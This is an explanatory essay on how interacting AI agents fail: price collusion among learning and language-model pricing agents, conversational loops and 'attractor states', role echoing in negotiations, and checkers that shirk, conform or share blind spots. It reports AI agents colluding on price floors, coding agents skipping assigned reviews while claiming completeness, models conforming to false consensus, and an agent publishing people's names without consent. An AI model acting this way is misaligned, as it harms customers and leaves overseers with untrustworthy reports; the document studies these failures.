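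In this market, sellers that tried a random price 1% of the time ended up at competitive prices regardless of the noise. But *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) finds that a small amount of randomness, such as in how the UCB algorithm breaks ties, may not be enough to keep prices competitive. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, show that even programs that experiment entirely at random can become linked through their estimates, an effect they call *spontaneous coupling*.

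The table of profits above shows roughly how the algorithms drive each other's prices up. Suppose two programs choose between 40 and 80 cents, and each corrects only its estimate for the price it just charged.

1. Both charge 80 cents and earn 19.2. Now and then one of them tries 40 cents, earns 24.0, and eventually switches.
2. The other now sells nothing at 80 cents, so it soon switches too. Both earn 14.4.
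3. Their estimates for 40 cents sink towards 14.4. Their estimates for 80 cents hardly move, because they seldom charge it, and still mostly reflect the time when both did.
4. At nearly the same moment, 80 cents starts to look better to both of them, and they go back to it.

The programs then repeat the cycle, and their prices are high most of the time. Whether this happens depends on how fast they learn about prices they rarely use. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the cycle can't happen if a program updates its estimates for all prices at the same speed, which it can do by calculating what the other prices would have earned.

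These two mechanisms resemble the failures of assumption in the previous section. A lone seller that uses UCB is guaranteed to find its most profitable price eventually, provided that each price earns the same on average whenever the seller tries it. A second learning program breaks that assumption because its own prices change as it learns. Neither program departs from its specification, unless the specification required good results against a rival that is also changing.

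### Sellers that reprice at different speeds

Prices can rise without any learning if one seller reacts faster than the other. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, analyse sellers that set prices by a rule based on the rival's price and differ in how often they can change them. In an earlier version of the paper, they used hourly data from five large online retailers. The retailers repriced at regular but different intervals, and the faster ones appeared to follow automatic rules based on rivals' prices.

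Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* gives the example of a retailer whose program always undercuts a slower rival by $3. The rival soon learns that the program will follow its price up or down, so a price cut wins it nothing and a price rise costs it less than it used to.

The effect is large in Hansen and colleagues' market. If the fast seller always charges 5 cents less than the slow one, the slow seller sells 0.45 − 0.3p units at a price of p dollars. Its best price is therefore 75 cents, and the fast seller charges 70. Both prices are close to the monopoly price, even though the fast seller only undercuts. If the fast seller instead picks its most profitable reply every time, the prices are about 46 and 42 cents, only a little above the competitive level.

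Both sellers may fully understand what is happening, and no punishment or mistaken estimate is involved. MacKay (2022) argues in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that this harm to consumers is distinct from collusion and comes from features that large online retailers already use.

### How often it happens

Most learning algorithms end up competing. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* proves this for one important class and finds it in simulations of most others. Prices stayed high only when all the sellers used the same version of certain algorithms, such as UCB, and the effect disappeared as the number of sellers grew. The paper concludes that people often overstate the risk.

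Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, ran seven learning algorithms against each other in every pairing, including each against itself. In their market, all customers buy from the cheaper seller. After 10 million periods, prices had become competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings without the UCB algorithm and in 5 of the 7 with it. When two copies of UCB competed, their prices stayed near the highest allowed.

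UCB competed normally against most of the other algorithms, so the result came from the pairing and not from a fault in UCB. These simulations also show that you can't infer much about real markets from any one algorithm, especially since firms rarely disclose which algorithms they use.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which must report their prices to a public database. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how the stations' profit margins changed after learning-based pricing software became widely available in 2017. Clark and Ershov explain the study's method in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023).

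No public record shows which stations bought the software. The researchers therefore looked for sudden changes in four aspects of each station's pricing: how many times a day it changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to changes in the oil price and in the local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes happened in the summer of 2017, when the software came on the market.

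Stations that adopt may differ from those that don't, for instance because they expect business to pick up. To get around this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, on the theory that headquarters often helps to pay for new technology. By this method, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. (The margin is only part of the price, so prices at the pump rose by a smaller percentage.)

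Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted algorithmic pricing, to almost 40% above those in markets where none had. A 2020 working paper by Assad and co-authors gave lower figures for the increase: 9% overall, none where one of two stations adopted, and 28% where both did. The estimates changed considerably before publication, but the contrast between partial and full adoption remained.

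That contrast is the strongest reason to attribute the gains to interaction. If stations gained only because the software predicted demand better, a station with no competitors should have gained too. Clark and Ershov also report that, where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The immediate matching of price cuts resembles the punishments in Calvano and colleagues' simulations.

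The researchers inferred adoption from behaviour, and their method fails if brands changed something else that affects margins while rolling out the software. They also don't know whether neighbouring stations used the same product. If the stations did, the vendor's program might have coordinated them directly, which is a different mechanism from separate programs reacting to each other. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

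### Pricing by language models

Language models don't need long training in each market, which removes the main practical doubt about Calvano and colleagues' result. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put OpenAI's GPT-4 into the same kind of simulated market for 300 periods. In each period, the model received its recent sales and profits, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and notes it had written for itself. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. Nothing in the prompt suggested collusion or mentioned that the competitor was also a program.

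The researchers compared two prompts that differed in a few lines. One repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to experiment and pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. In 21 runs with each prompt, both led to prices above the competitive level. The prompt that stressed profitability led to higher prices than the other, and to total profits close to a monopoly's. A user could easily write either prompt without thinking about competition.

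Part of the reason may be the worry about price wars in the models' notes. Of the 221 sentences that expressed a wish to avoid a price war, about 60% came from the prompt that led to higher prices. When the researchers rewound the simulations and replaced a model's notes with one such sentence, the model set substantially higher prices. This shows that worry about price wars can raise prices, but not that it is the main cause, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the notes mentioned price wars.

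In the August 2026 update of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2, for pairs of different pricing algorithms, and when demand is noisy. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) raises the fair objection that studies in this area typically use identical or nearly identical agents, while real firms have different models, prompts and information.

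Prices also depend on how a firm connects the model to the market. Bichler and colleagues found that language models could keep prices high when they received the full history of both sellers' prices and set one price every period, even in the harsh market where most learning algorithms price competitively. In another set-up, which is cheaper to run, the model received only a summary of past results. Every 25 periods it chose a set of probabilities, from which a program drew the prices. Two sellers using this set-up moved towards competitive prices.

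When Bichler and colleagues mixed different set-ups, prices sometimes never settled. One model held a high price, and its rival learned to stay just below it. Occasionally, the first model briefly cut its price to win some customers, then raised it again. Both sellers' prices stayed above cost throughout. An inspector could not have predicted this from the prompts and the firms' choice of models alone.

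Agents can also divide up a market without talking. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language models acted as firms, chose how much of several goods to produce, and came to specialise in different goods.

If agents can talk, they may collude outright. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game from August 2026 among three to eight agents. All paid the same wholesale price, and each had to maximise its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that models from every major developer behaved similarly in a simulated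 auction.

Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public board of listings, and Anthropic counts this as collusion too. It may be, but matching prices alone don't establish collusion, because sellers with identical costs and products would also charge identical prices under fierce competition. Those prices would be much closer to the wholesale price, but Anthropic does not report how far above wholesale the agents' matched prices were.

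In one version of the game, an agent that agrees to a price floor is faulty if its specification includes obeying competition law. In the other, an agent that reads a public board and sets a profitable price probably hasn't violated its specification, so that version would be an interaction failure.

### Did anything fail?

A natural objection is that the pricing programs in these studies succeeded, since they earned the profit sellers asked for, and that if anything failed, it was the market.

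Much of this objection is right. The test for an interaction failure requires a goal for the whole system, and nobody designed the German petrol market or wrote down what it was for. If only the sellers' goals count, high margins are not a failure. But customers and competition authorities expect rivalry in a market to keep prices down. By that standard, the objection describes an interaction failure, because every program did what its owner asked and the market still did not keep prices down. The petrol stations, at least, also meet the third part of the test, because their software did not raise margins when only one of two neighbours had it.

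The objection is weaker when the sellers lose too. Nobody was likely to pay $23 million for a book about flies, so the price did not help profnath or bordeebook. In some of Fish and colleagues' runs, the models set prices above even the monopoly level, so their owners would have earned more if both had charged less.

Not every pricing algorithm harms customers. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, reports evidence that landlords' software can make rents follow the market more closely, and so lower them in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better forecasts also tempt cartel members to cheat by cutting prices when they expect high demand.

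Competition law is hard to apply to these cases because it generally targets agreements between competitors. Clark and Ershov write that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own does not violate competition statutes in most jurisdictions, even if prices rise as a result. Recent American state laws deal mainly with software that competitors share. In 2025, New York banned landlords from using programs that coordinate rents, and California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more firms use. Neither law targets separate programs that reach high prices by reacting to each other. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test algorithms in simulated markets and flag any that punish a competitor's price cut. This test would catch the programs that Calvano and colleagues trained, but it would miss those of Hansen and colleagues, which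 don't take competitors' prices as input.

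## Why do language models talking to each other loop or lose their roles?

Two language models in conversation form the same kind of loop as two pricing programs, but they exchange text instead of prices. Each model writes its reply from a prompt containing its instructions and the conversation so far, and that reply becomes part of the other model's prompt. If both models tend to answer thanks with slightly warmer thanks, the loop gain is above 1 and the messages grow warmer each turn.

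Developers trained these models mainly to talk to people. The training conversations usually have a user, who wants something, and an assistant, who provides it. When two models talk, each typically takes the assistant's role and receives the other's messages as if a user had sent them. A human user would change the subject, point out mistakes and leave when the conversation was over, but often neither model does any of this.

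### Automatic replies to automatic replies

E-mail had a simpler version of the problem. Suppose two colleagues go on holiday, and each sets up a program that answers every incoming message with an away notice. Once one program sends the other a notice, they can keep answering each other until a mailbox fills up or somebody steps in, even though each is doing exactly what its owner asked.

The remedy is an internet standard, RFC 3834, *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), which sets out how programs that answer e-mail should behave. Moore also mentions a worse kind of loop, "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which each message triggers several more. If every message triggered two replies, the twentieth round alone would produce over a million messages.

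Under the standard, a program must not blindly answer every message it receives. It should also mark its own replies with a header called Auto-Submitted, so that other programs can recognise them as automatic and leave them unanswered. A program working alone could limit how often it replies, but it could only guess whether a person had written a message. With the header, the sender supplies that information, so the fix is in the protocol, the rules for exchanging messages.

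The standard also changed what counts as a fault. Before it, a program that answered every message could meet its specification, and a loop between two such programs was an interaction failure. Now, a program that is supposed to follow the standard but answers marked messages is itself faulty.

Loops persisted for a while because developers had to add the rule to each program. Just before the standard came out, Woodhouse (2004) complained in *Stopping out-of-office auto-reply mail loops* that many autoresponders were broken. More than four years after the standard was published, Dovetail Software's *Avoid Mickey Mouse Email Loops* (2009) was still explaining the header to developers.

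### Agents with no way to stop

Unlike an out-of-office program, a language model can often detect that a conversation is over, but it can't stop replying if the software around it requires a reply to every message. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the report a developer publishes about a new model, describes an informal test in which a user repeatedly sent Claude Sonnet 3.5 the word "hi". The model wrote that it would stop responding, and then replied with the text "[No response]".

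*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in agents that had their own memory, e-mail accounts and access to the chat service Discord. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. One agent, Ash, had published researchers' names without their consent, and an angry researcher pressed it to leave the server. Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered again whenever somebody new addressed it. It had no mute function, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly calibrated agent would have failed here.

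In the same study, a researcher who did not own Ash or another agent, Flux, told the two to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (words and word fragments), a modest amount, roughly the length of a short novel. The agents also designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

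This is weak evidence that agents fall into endless conversations by themselves, because the instruction practically guaranteed one. The researchers designed the test after the agents' owner, alarmed by an apparent loop, shut Flux down. It turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. In another attempt, a researcher only asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and started posting its source code, but sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation after about six minutes.

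### Conversations that drift into gratitude and emoji

For its Claude Opus 4 system card (2025), Anthropic ran 200 open-ended conversations between two copies of the model, each lasting 30 turns, with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". Nearly all of them turned quickly to consciousness and the models' own existence. The models then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. One transcript contained 2,725 copies of a spiral emoji. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and had not intentionally trained the model for it.

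When the two copies could end the conversation, they ended it after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but usually stopped before the spiritual phase. The later phases therefore depended partly on neither copy being able to leave.

The endings also changed from one model to the next. For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models:

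| Model | Type of ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

The spiritual ending disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward, but two newer models ended up exchanging emoji instead. Training can evidently remove a particular ending without removing the tendency to become repetitive. In one conversation between two copies of Mythos Preview, one promised not to answer any more symbols and the other thanked it, but a turtle emoji followed.

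Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes something similar in a working business, a small office shop run by an agent called Claudius. Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, and gave the two a private channel for discussing strategy. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the agents had chatted all night, with exchanges spiralling into "eternal transcendence". In one message, an agent gave a duration of 12 hours and 47 minutes, but it also boasted of an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents", so the figure may be unreliable. Anthropic reports no cost. It eventually solved the problem with "more aggressive prompting".

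Both shop agents ran on the same model, as did the paired copies. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) tested what happens when the models differ. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, assigning one model to support a statement and the other to oppose it. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers, chosen so that similar texts get similar numbers, and compared where the debates ended.

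Ko and Geiping found that each model had its own typical endpoint when it debated a copy of itself. When two different models debated, their endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together. The researchers scored how far each model moved from its own typical endpoint (0) toward its partner's (1). GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67, while Claude Haiku averaged 0.27. All the models also shifted considerably in other directions, which the partner's influence doesn't explain.

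Some of the influence was visible in the text, where Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners began to do so too. This fits well with Anthropic's finding that half of the conversations between two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 were mainly about the conversation itself.

### Customers that talk like hotel staff

An agent can also leave its assigned role and take on that of the agent it is talking to, a failure called echoing. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, studied this in agents that negotiate on behalf of different parties. In one hotel booking, the hotel's agent offered to add late checkout for $20, bringing the price to $160 a night. The customer's agent replied as though it were the hotel's agent, saying "I've saved that offer for you" and asking whether it could assist with anything else.

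In the formal model, each agent has an identity, an objective, a set of tools, a utility function that scores the outcome, and a language model that chooses its actions. At turn t, an agent receives its partner's last message, m(t−1), and writes m(t) using a private state that includes its instructions, tool results and record of the conversation. The agents share only their messages. An agent echoes at turn t if the language or decisions in m(t) fit its partner's identity instead of its own.

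The researchers tested 22 versions of the customer's agent, which differed in model and in how much the model reasoned before replying. They paired each with three versions of the seller's agent, for 66 pairings. In three domains, the customer's agent booked hotel rooms, bought cars or procured industrial supplies. In a fourth, a patient's agent consulted a doctor's agent. The researchers ran more than 2,500 conversations, which either side could end.

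OpenAI's GPT-4o read each whole conversation and judged whether any message was out of role, which agent had sent it, and where this first happened. People who reviewed 150 conversations agreed with its verdict 91.1% of the time. The absolute rates are less certain than this agreement suggests, because on a sample where GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of conversations, three other models found it in 38% to 46%.

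In the three sales domains, echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the worst in each, at 64% to 73%, while GPT-5 stayed between 2% and 10%. GPT-4o ranged from 17% in supply procurement to 58% in car sales. In medical consultations, most models never echoed.

Conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, and the echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, typically near the end, when the agents were confirming the deal. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that models lose track of their instructions as a conversation gets longer, but the stage of the negotiation may matter more than its length. The two models that echoed least, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, also started earliest, at around turns 3 and 4.

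A score based on completed tasks doesn't reflect any of this, because the hotel's agent made the booking. The researchers looked for echoing only in successful conversations, which were 93.2% of the total. In their published sample instructions, a customer's agent gains a point for each dollar below $150, loses one for each dollar above it, and gains three for late checkout. The customer's agent therefore lost 20 points and gained 3 by accepting the late checkout.

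However, this doesn't show that echoing causes bad deals. In the paper's example where the customer's agent kept its role throughout, it agreed to pay $175.

### What reduced echoing

Reasoning hardly reduced echoing. Models that reason before they answer echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models that don't, and the rate was nearly the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

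Clearer instructions had mixed effects. The strongest instructions told the customer's agent that it represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate still stayed above 60%.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also tried adding a reminder of the agent's identity to its past messages every few turns, but this backfired. One customer's agent treated the reminder as part of its own style. It wrote a message in the voice of hotel staff, then ended it with a heading about its identity and the sentence "You are a customer agent."

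A change to the message format worked much better. Each reply had to have two fields, one naming the agent's role and one containing the message, and only the message went to the other agent. Echoing fell to about 9%. The format probably helps because a model writes its reply in order, so it restates its role just before writing the message. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because the researchers could not test the format on the Gemini models, which included the worst performer.

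The two-field reply, like the e-mail header, is a rule about messages and required no change to the models. But the header gives the receiving program information it lacked, while the role field reminds the sender of something already in its instructions. This makes echoing look more like a weakness in the agent.

### Is an agent that loses its role faulty?

By the strict test, an agent that loses its role is usually a faulty component. An agent told to represent the customer departs from its specification when it writes on behalf of the hotel, whatever provoked the switch.

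Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute echoing to training that rewards models for behaving like helpful service staff. The best argument for calling echoing an interaction failure is that the model may still meet its specification, even though the agent built on it does not. If the developer promises only that the model will keep its role when it talks to a person, that promise doesn't cover conversations with another model. This argument gets weaker as developers increasingly sell their models for use in groups of agents.

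The hotel conversation fits the training explanation quite well. The customer's agent was shopping for a human client and had a tool for saving offers, so "I've saved that offer for you" would have been sensible to say to its client. The agent may have mistaken the hotel's agent for that client. This mistake can't explain other cases, such as a customer's agent that welcomed the guest to the hotel. The researchers also found that customers' agents echoed more than sellers' agents, as the explanation predicts, but they had chosen sellers that seldom echo.

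Shekkizhar and colleagues did not test how much the partner matters, for example by pairing the same customer's agent with a human or with a fixed script of a seller's messages. They argue that a person would normally correct the slip, which may be true. But their measure counts a conversation as soon as one slip occurs, so a human partner would lower the rate only by preventing slips.

The indirect evidence suggests that both the model and its partner matter. Some customer models echoed more than ten times as often as others when facing the same three sellers, so the choice of model matters a lot. In Ko and Geiping's debates, Grok 4.1 held on to an extreme position while the GPT models tended to soften theirs, and some GPT models assigned to oppose a statement became more supportive of it. The same experiments also show that a model's behaviour changes with its partner.

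A model can drift into emoji without a second model. Anthropic also sent Mythos Preview only "hi" on every turn, regardless of its replies. The model invented increasingly elaborate stories for 50 to 100 turns, and eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi". Similarly, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 reached the spiritual state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, where it had a specific task or role.

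It is unclear whether the paired Claude models were faulty, because nobody had given them a task to abandon. Claudius and Seymour Cash did have a task, and they strayed from it by talking about transcendence all night. The stronger examples of interaction failure are conversations that continue only because neither agent can leave. Two polite agents that must answer every message, for example, will keep exchanging goodbyes.

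## Why can more checkers let more errors through?

People often make a group of agents more reliable by having some of them check the others' work. Suppose a drug company uses three agents to produce patient leaflets. A writer drafts each leaflet from the company's product database. A reviewer compares the draft with the database and tidies the language. A publisher formats approved drafts and puts them online. On Monday the company lowers the recommended dose of a medicine, but the database updates only at the end of the month, as its specification allows. On Tuesday the publisher puts a leaflet online with the old dose.

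The writer has been told that a reviewer will check the figures. The reviewer has been told that the database is authoritative and that the publisher handles final clearance. The publisher has been told that an approved draft is ready to go out. Each set of instructions is reasonable on its own, but together they leave a *verification gap*, a check that no agent performs because each assumes that another will. As with Abadi and Lamport's circular promises, the problem appears only when you follow the assumptions from one part to the next. Any of the three agents could have compared the dose with the company's latest notice if told to, so this is an interaction failure in the strict sense.

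Reid and colleagues use the term "task verification gap" for the case where no agent compares the system's output with the user's overall task. They warn that this can happen wherever an organisation verifies only the behaviour of individual agents.

Extra checkers can also catch fewer errors than expected even when every check is assigned to a specific checker. Each may examine less because others are present, or they may all examine everything and make the same mistakes.

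### The arithmetic of three checkers

Suppose one checker examines every item and catches 90% of the errors, so 10% get through. The company adds two more checkers who are just as good. Because each knows there are three of them, each examines only a random third of the items. A checker now catches a given error only if it picks that item, which has a probability of 1/3, and then spots the error, which has a probability of 0.9. The probability of both is 0.3, so all three miss the error with probability 0.7³, or about 34%, more than three times the rate with one checker.

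Most of the missed errors are in items that no checker examined, which make up (2/3)³, or 30%, of the total. If the checkers can't coordinate, each has to examine about 60% of the items for the three to do as well as one. Adding checkers lets more errors through if each examines proportionally fewer items. With ten checkers who each examine a random tenth, 39% of errors get through.

If all three checkers examine everything and their misses are independent, only 0.1³, or 0.1%, of errors will get through. But suppose that 8 of every 100 errors are of a kind that none of the three can detect, and that each checker misses 2 of the other 92 at random. All three will almost never miss the same one of those 92, so about 8% of errors will get through.

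| Arrangement | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| One checker examines everything | 10% |
| Three each examine a random third | 34% |
| Three each examine a different, assigned third | 10% |
| Three examine everything, with independent misses | 0.1% |
| Three examine everything, with shared blind spots | 8% |

Shared blind spots alone can't make three checkers worse than one, but they do harm when someone believes the 0.1% figure and relaxes other checks, for instance by dropping the final human review.

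A catch rate of 90% is also optimistic. In a trial described in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 522 peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors, and short training courses helped only modestly.

### Guards, nurses and independent programmers

These problems are much older than language models. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards at nuclear sites can make the sites less secure. The guards may fail for the same reason or leave the work to each other, and managers who feel safer may take more risks.

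Psychologists have studied the second of these since the 1960s, when John Darley and Bibb Latané found that people are less likely to help someone in need when there are more witnesses. One explanation is *diffusion of responsibility*, in which the witnesses divide the obligation among themselves. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (2026) notes that the effect weakens or reverses when the situation is clearly dangerous and the witnesses are competent to help.

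Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs before giving them. Koyama and colleagues reviewed the research in 2020 and found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking prevents more errors than single checking. The second check is hardly independent if the second nurse already knows the first nurse's answer.

In a classic engineering test of shared mistakes, published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same program from one specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than if their failures had been independent.

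### Do agents check less when others will check too?

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. So in just over half of all runs, the next stage would have had no warning that some files were unread. The figures don't show why the agents skipped files, but the arithmetic is the same whether a checker relies on other checkers or stops early.

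In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) tested whether the presence of others is itself a cause. They asked three models to find an identification number by following a chain of three facts through a noisy log. The prompt always included a wrong number as a preliminary guess. In some runs, they also told the model that a named AI auditor would evaluate its answer and correct any errors, although no auditor existed.

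Telling the models that one auditor would check their work usually had little effect on their accuracy. Accuracy changed by at most 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and background text. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25%.

When there were two or more auditors, the researchers also told the model that the auditors had already agreed on the wrong number. With two, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% to 23% on another set of texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell as low as 59%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected. Shehata and Li call this a bystander effect and "cognitive loafing", but it looks much more like conformity, because the models gave way to a claimed consensus, while bystanders do less because somebody else might act. On the texts where its accuracy fell to 23%, GPT-5.4 often cited the right facts in its reasoning and then gave the wrong answer.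 Accuracy was usually lowest with two auditors and recovered somewhat with more.

How much an agent loses by checking has a clearer effect. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a game in which two agents each choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only an agent's partner can find out which one. An agent can use its turn to answer a question of its own and earn 0.35 points, or to check its partner's options and lose k points. It earns another 0.15 points if its own final choice is right and 0.50 if both agents' choices are right.

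If both agents check, each gets 0.65 − k, and if neither does, each gets 0.35. Both are therefore better off if they both check than if neither does, as long as k is below 0.30. But an agent whose partner checks can skip its own check and get 0.50. Once k is above 0.15, each does better by leaving the checking to the other.

GPT-5.6 Sol checked in 98.9% of cases when checking cost 0.15, in 70.0% when it cost 0.30, and in 4.4% when it cost 0.40. The decline is weaker evidence of shirking than it looks, because the steepest fall came once checking was no longer worthwhile even for the pair as a whole.

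To isolate the shirking better, Malenfant ran a second experiment that scripted the partner's behaviour and varied the tested agent's share of the team's reward. Sol never checked when its share was slightly less than the points it would spend on checking, and always checked when its share was slightly more. In both cases, a check would have earned the team more points than Sol spent on it. Sol understood the payoffs perfectly and maximised its own, so the team lost points because of how the reward was split. Other models followed the incentive less closely. Across all the decisions where checking would lose them points, Claude Opus 4.8 still checked 46.3% of the time and Fable 5 checked 97.9% of the time, though both also understood the payoffs.

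Language models sometimes check too much. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) let models pay to test a collaborator before relying on its work. The test wasn't worth its price in 32 of the 74 scenarios, but six models kept buying it, including a Gemini model in 26 of the 32 and a Claude Sonnet model in 29. Models also failed to buy some tests that were worth the price. So language models probably don't have a general tendency to leave checks to others.

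### Checkers that follow the crowd

Conformity matters more when agents can see each other's verdicts as they work. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 168,480 agents, built on 13 models, recommended songs from a list of 48 that no model had seen before. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics, and decided which to recommend. Some agents chose alone. Others worked one after another in separate groups of 720 and saw how many recommendations each song already had.

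Agents that saw the counts made very different choices from those the same model made alone. The gap was on average about nine times as large as in a well-known experiment with human listeners, and about four times as large when the list was also sorted by popularity. For all 13 models, when the list was sorted, the choices of a group's first 30 agents predicted later choices better than the songs' own appeal did. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was sorted.

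The comparison is loose, because taste in songs has no right answer and the human listeners heard music while the agents only read lyrics. But checking can share one feature of the design: each agent saw the counts before choosing which songs to open, and it could recommend only songs it had opened. Reviewers that can see where their colleagues found problems might likewise all read the same passages and leave the rest unread.

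Agents that interact can make a worse forecast than agents that work separately. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) connected copies of one Claude model in five different ways and had each arrangement estimate probabilities for 100 questions from a prediction market. On a question about the price of crude oil, where the answer turned out to be yes, agents that worked separately had a pooled estimate of 58%. Agents that criticised each other's estimates ended up at 12%, and agents that had to converge on a number ended up at 15%. Forced convergence also had the worst score over all 100 questions, but none of the differences between arrangements was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

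### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Agents that never communicate can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong.

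Two models' wrong answers can easily match more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The measure also covers only how similar the errors are, not how often two models err on the same question. Still, an identical wrong answer is the worst kind for a checker because it looks like confirmation.

Kim and colleagues showed this by using some of the models as judges in place of the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They also underrated more accurate models, whose right answers they sometimes counted as wrong. A stronger checker doesn't fully solve the problem, because the mistakes of more accurate models were also more alike, even when the models came from different companies.

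*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges was worth only about 2.2 independent votes because their errors were correlated. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, n votes carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so the paper's result corresponds to a ρ of about 0.39. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be worth at most 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes. Judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing.

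Those judges came from seven model families. Many real pipelines are less varied. Bhardwaj and colleagues observe that a reviewer is very often the same model as the writer, with a different prompt.

### Reviewers that spoil correct work

The checkers discussed so far can only catch an error or miss it. Many reviewing agents can also rewrite the answer, so adding one can make the result worse. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) had a planner propose an answer, an executor solve the task with that answer in view, and a critic review the result and give the final answer.

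Gemini 2.5 Pro working alone got one of 127 programming questions wrong. A three-stage pipeline with Gemini in the first two roles and GPT-4o as the critic got 36 wrong. GPT-4o alone got 39 wrong, so the critic apparently replaced most of Gemini's better answers with its own. When Barrak ran the same three stages with a structured handoff, which validated each answer and passed it on in a consistent format, the pipeline got two wrong.

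Across all the experiments, Barrak's critics helped more than they hurt. Depending on the model, they corrected 2.7% to 5.2% of answers and turned 0.3% to 1.9% from right to wrong. These percentages appear to be shares of all questions, including the many that were already right, so they probably don't support Reid and colleagues' reading that later agents correct only a small fraction of earlier errors. On one set of exam questions, GPT-4o got about 40% wrong as planner. After Claude and Gemini had taken their turns, only 9% were wrong, so the later stages must have corrected most of GPT-4o's errors.

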